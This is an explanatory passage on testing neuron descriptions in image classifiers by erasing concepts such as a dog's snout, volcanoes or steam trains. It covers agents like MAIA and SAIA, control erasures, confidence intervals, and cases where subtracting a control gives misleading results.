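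Another experiment gives better evidence that the agent's tests are useful. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on computer-generated images of four dog breeds, in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background. MAIA examined 50 units and chose 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier that used only these units was 83.7 percent accurate on generated images that paired the breeds with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network and about 70.5 percent for 22 units chosen at random. The researchers still warn that MAIA needs supervision, because it tends to look for confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few images.

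Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, extended this approach with SAIA, which studies models' object scores instead of single units. For example, it might test whether a vase detector relies on flowers. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA generates images of vases with and without flowers, and starts a new round of experiments if the scores don't differ enough. Because both sets show vases, this is closer to a removal test than comparing masks with buses. But the images are not edited versions of each other, so they also differ in other ways.

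Li and colleagues tested SAIA on ten artificial detectors that each depended on two attributes. Five required both attributes, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, while the other five required only one of the two. SAIA found both attributes for four of the detectors that required both, but for only one of those that required either. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops searching once it has found one attribute. The second attribute also makes the first harder to detect, because a metal bench still gets a high score if it is on a beach. For the detector that accepted either wood or a beach, SAIA's description was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

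They also checked some of SAIA's conclusions on real photos. SAIA had found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On generated pictures, the average pedestrian score was 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one. On real photos, the scores were 0.49 and 0.07, so the difference was twice as large. For CLIP's reliance on classrooms to recognise teachers, the difference shrank from 0.05 on generated pictures to 0.02 on real photos. Both effects had the same direction on real photos as on generated pictures, but the generated pictures were a poor guide to their size.

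OpenMAIA, released in 2025, is a version of MAIA built from open models. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, used it to name learned features in an image encoder based on CLIP. Their instructions treat the name of an object as only a first guess. The agent has to find out whether the feature responds to the object's shape, texture or colour, to one part of it, or to its background. The instructions suggest three kinds of edit:

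- recolour the image or remove its colour
- swap or blur the texture but keep the outline
- crop the image to one part, the whole object or the background.

The agent must also say which attributes the feature doesn't need, and how confident it is.

These edits have side effects. Blurring the texture of a snout also softens the edges inside it. If the software enlarges a cropped snout to fill the network's input, the crop changes the snout's size as well as its surroundings. In their instructions, Stammer and colleagues don't ask for a control edit that would reveal such effects, and they recommend small experiments with one to three pictures at a time.

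OpenMAIA named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but some of the images that activated it probably showed a chainsaw handle. A removal test might not reveal this mistake. Erasing the nozzle from a photo of a petrol station also erases its handle, so the activation would fall and seem to confirm the name. Replacing the nozzle with another tool that has a similar handle would be more informative, because the activation should stay high.

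### Removing volcanoes and steam trains

Among these systems, the test by Zaigrajew and colleagues is the closest to erasing a snout from a photo and reading one unit. They used it to check the descriptions that LINE had given to units in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of photos of scenes. The units are in the layer that averages each filter's responses over all positions. The test has four steps:

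1. Choose photos that strongly activate the unit and show the object in its description.
2. Give each photo to Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an image editor that follows written instructions, with a request such as "Remove the volcano from the image".
3. Run the original and edited photos through the network.
4. Compare the unit's activation on the two.

The activations of the "volcano" and "steam train" units fell to nearly zero, and removing or altering the barometer lowered the activation of a unit labelled "barometer".

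A fall to nearly zero is good evidence that the unit depended on something the editor removed, since the edit itself would otherwise have had to suppress the unit almost completely in a photo that still looks natural. But Zaigrajew and colleagues don't describe a control edit, so it isn't clear how much the activation would have fallen if the editor had removed something else.

Any edit will probably lower the unit's activation somewhat, because the photos were chosen for their high activation. That activation depends partly on details of lighting and framing that happen to raise it, and changing these at random will lower it more often than raise it further. A volcano can also fill half the photo, and the editor then has to replace much of the scene along with it.

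In an appendix, Zaigrajew and colleagues show a wider set of edits. The editor failed to remove the object from two photos for unit 168 and from one for unit 1099. For unit 489, the removals mostly worked, but the editor sometimes changed unrelated features, and the activation rose in one of the six photos.

The editor also sometimes returned a photo of a different size. When Zaigrajew and colleagues edited more images, they noticed that the change in size alone could lower activations. This may be because software usually rescales and crops each photo to a fixed square before the network receives it. If the edited photo has different proportions, cropping may remove a different strip at the edges, and rescaling may blur details by a different amount.

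Incomplete removal understates the unit's reliance on the concept, while a fall in activation caused by the change of size overstates it. The two errors could cancel, leaving a plausible average that is wrong for every photo. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that someone still has to inspect the edited images.

### Subtracting a control erasure

A control erasure estimates how much of the fall comes from the erasure itself. In the photo of the dog on the lawn, a researcher erases the snout in one copy and a patch of lawn of the same size and shape in another. The table gives invented activations for a unit labelled "dog snout", with both a grey fill and inpainting.

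| | Grey | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Snout erased | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Lawn erased | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Fall when the snout is erased | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Fall when the lawn is erased | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Net effect of the snout | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Without the control, the snout appears to account for three quarters of the activation when it is covered with grey and three eighths when it is inpainted. After subtracting the control, the estimate is just under a third with either method. Most of the fall with grey came from placing a grey patch in the photo.

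If xₛ is the photo with the snout erased and xₗ is the photo with the lawn erased, the net effect is

[a(x) − a(xₛ)] − [a(x) − a(xₗ)] = a(xₗ) − a(xₛ)

The original photo's activation cancels out, so the net effect is the difference between the activations for the two erased photos. The original activation is still worth recording because it shows how large the artifact is. Suppose the artifact is 20 percent larger at the snout than on the lawn. The net effect is then too high by 0.7 with grey but by only 0.08 with inpainting. So even with a control, it is better to use a fill that produces a smaller artifact.

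The control region should be as similar to the snout as possible, including in brightness and texture, but without the concept. Averaging over several positions on the lawn makes the result depend less on any one of them.

A patch of fur on the dog's side might match the snout better than the lawn does. But if the unit also responds to fur, erasing the patch removes part of what activates it, and subtracting the resulting drop makes the snout's effect look too small. The lawn can cause the same error. If grass contributes 0.5 to the unit's activation, the snout's net effect will be too low by 0.5. Using both fur and lawn as controls shows how much the result depends on the choice of control.

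Large concepts are harder to control for. If a volcano fills more than half the photo, no equally large region is free of it. One option is to remove a different object of similar size from another photo that also activates the unit, but then the two photos differ in more than the erased object.

### Other checks

An editor can change the photo outside the region it was meant to edit. To measure the effect on the unit's activation, a researcher can use the same editor to make a change that shouldn't matter to the unit, such as removing a fallen leaf from the edge of the lawn. If the activation drops from 8.0 to 7.3, about 0.7 of the drop after any other edit may come from the editor's processing. This check could have revealed the effect of the changed image size in Zaigrajew and colleagues' test. Researchers can remove much of the problem by returning every edited photo to its original size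 and copying back the original pixels outside the mask.

Testing several fills is useful because each has different side effects. If the net effects differ across fills, at least one fill either introduced an artifact that did not cancel or failed to remove the concept.

Someone also has to check that each edit removed the snout, and should do so before seeing the activations, so that the activations can't influence which edits they discard.

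An agent can do some of this checking. Li and colleagues replaced the prompt with an empty one in half of SAIA's requests to its image generator, so the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem in 80 percent of the affected trials. An agent would probably miss more failures in a removal test, because a faint snout left behind by an image editor is much harder to notice than a picture of the wrong subject.

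If an editor has redrawn the whole image, pasting the original snout back into the edited version provides another check. The activation should return to about 8.0. If it reaches only 6.5, the other 1.5 was lost through changes elsewhere in the image or through the seam around the pasted snout. If only the pixels under the mask have changed, pasting the snout back restores the original photo, so the check adds no information.

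Researchers can test whether the snout is sufficient to activate the unit by pasting it into a photo that doesn't activate the unit. This test also needs a control, such as an equally large piece of fur pasted in the same place, because pasting in a patch can itself change the activation. In Hesse and colleagues' experiment, random patches lowered the average activation by about 10 percent.

Finally, one photo is not enough. The researcher should calculate the net effect separately for each photo and then average the results. If s is the standard deviation of the net effects and n is the number of photos, a 95 percent confidence interval is

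average ± t · s/√n

where t is about 2 for large samples and somewhat larger for small ones. Suppose the average is 2.5 and s is 1.5. With six photos, the interval runs from 0.9 to 4.1, so the snout could account for anything from a ninth to half of the original activation of 8.0. With 36 photos, it runs from 2.0 to 3.0.

The photos should include some with moderate activations, because a unit may respond to different things in its top images than in the rest. The interval covers only the variation between photos, so if every control patch is on a bright lawn and every snout is dark, adding photos will narrow the interval without correcting the resulting error.

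### When the subtraction fails

The calculation assumes that the artifact is additive and equally large in both places. If e is the effect of the snout and c is the artifact, then

a(xₛ) = a(x) − e − c

a(xₗ) = a(x) − c

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves e. Several common kinds of unit can break this assumption.

Units that respond to edges or texture are one example. A grey patch on a sunlit lawn has a strong border and replaces the fine texture of the grass, but on a greyish snout its border may be weak. In the example with grey, suppose the artifact is 3.5 on the lawn and 1.5 on the snout. The snout's real effect is then 6.0 − 1.5 = 4.5, so the net effect of 2.5 is much too low.

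Rectified units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, can also give misleading results. Suppose the sum is 8 for the original photo, the snout contributes 5, and the fill lowers the sum by 6 wherever it is placed. Erasing the lawn, which contributes nothing, leaves 8 − 6 = 2. Erasing the snout gives 8 − 5 − 6 = −3, which the unit outputs as 0. The measured effect of the snout is therefore 2 instead of 5, because the output cannot fall below zero. Comparing the sums before rectification gives the correct value of 5, so they are worth recording when the software allows it.

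The same rule can make the effect look too large when a filter's responses are averaged over the image. Suppose the filter's sum is 10 at the snout and −4 on the lawn, and the fill lowers both by 3. On the lawn, the output is zero before and after, so the control shows no artifact. At the snout, losing the concept lowers the output by 5 and the fill lowers it by another 3, so it falls from 10 to 2. Subtracting the control's change of zero leaves an estimated effect of 8, although only 5 is due to the concept. Averaging over positions makes these numbers smaller but does not correct the error.

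Taking the highest value in the image, as MAIA does, causes a different problem. Suppose a unit's value is 8 at the snout and 0 everywhere else, but rises to 5 at the corners of a grey patch. With the patch on the lawn as a control, the highest value is still 8, so grey appears to have no effect. With the patch on the snout, the highest value is 5. The net effect is therefore 3, although the unit's original response depended entirely on the snout. A map of the unit's activations would show its response to the patch on the lawn.

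Erasing a region can also weaken a unit's response by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. The researcher should then divide the two activations rather than subtract them. If the original photo gives 8.0, the natural snoutless photo would give 5.0, and the fill halves every activation, then erasing the lawn gives 4.0 and erasing the snout gives 2.5. The difference is 1.5, half the true effect of 3.0, but the ratio is 2.5/4.0 = 0.625, the same as 5.0/8.0.

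Using two fills can help decide whether to subtract or divide. In the example of the dog on the lawn, the differences were nearly equal, at 2.5 with grey and 2.6 with inpainting, but the ratios were 2.0/4.5 = 0.44 and 5.0/7.6 = 0.66. An additive artifact therefore fits these numbers better. This could be a coincidence in a single photo, but the same pattern across many photos would be more convincing.

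Skipping the region instead of filling it still requires a control, because dropping tokens changes how a transformer divides its attention. The artifact may again differ between the snout and the lawn if the snout's tokens received more attention.

Researchers could test the whole procedure on Rott Shaham and colleagues' artificial units, because the concepts those units depend on are known. If removing stripes from a photo had no clear net effect on the "stripes" unit, something would be wrong with the edits or the controls. A good result would be less informative about real networks, because the artificial units are complete object detectors, and a hidden unit in a ResNet-50 may react quite differently to a grey patch or a badly redrawn lawn.
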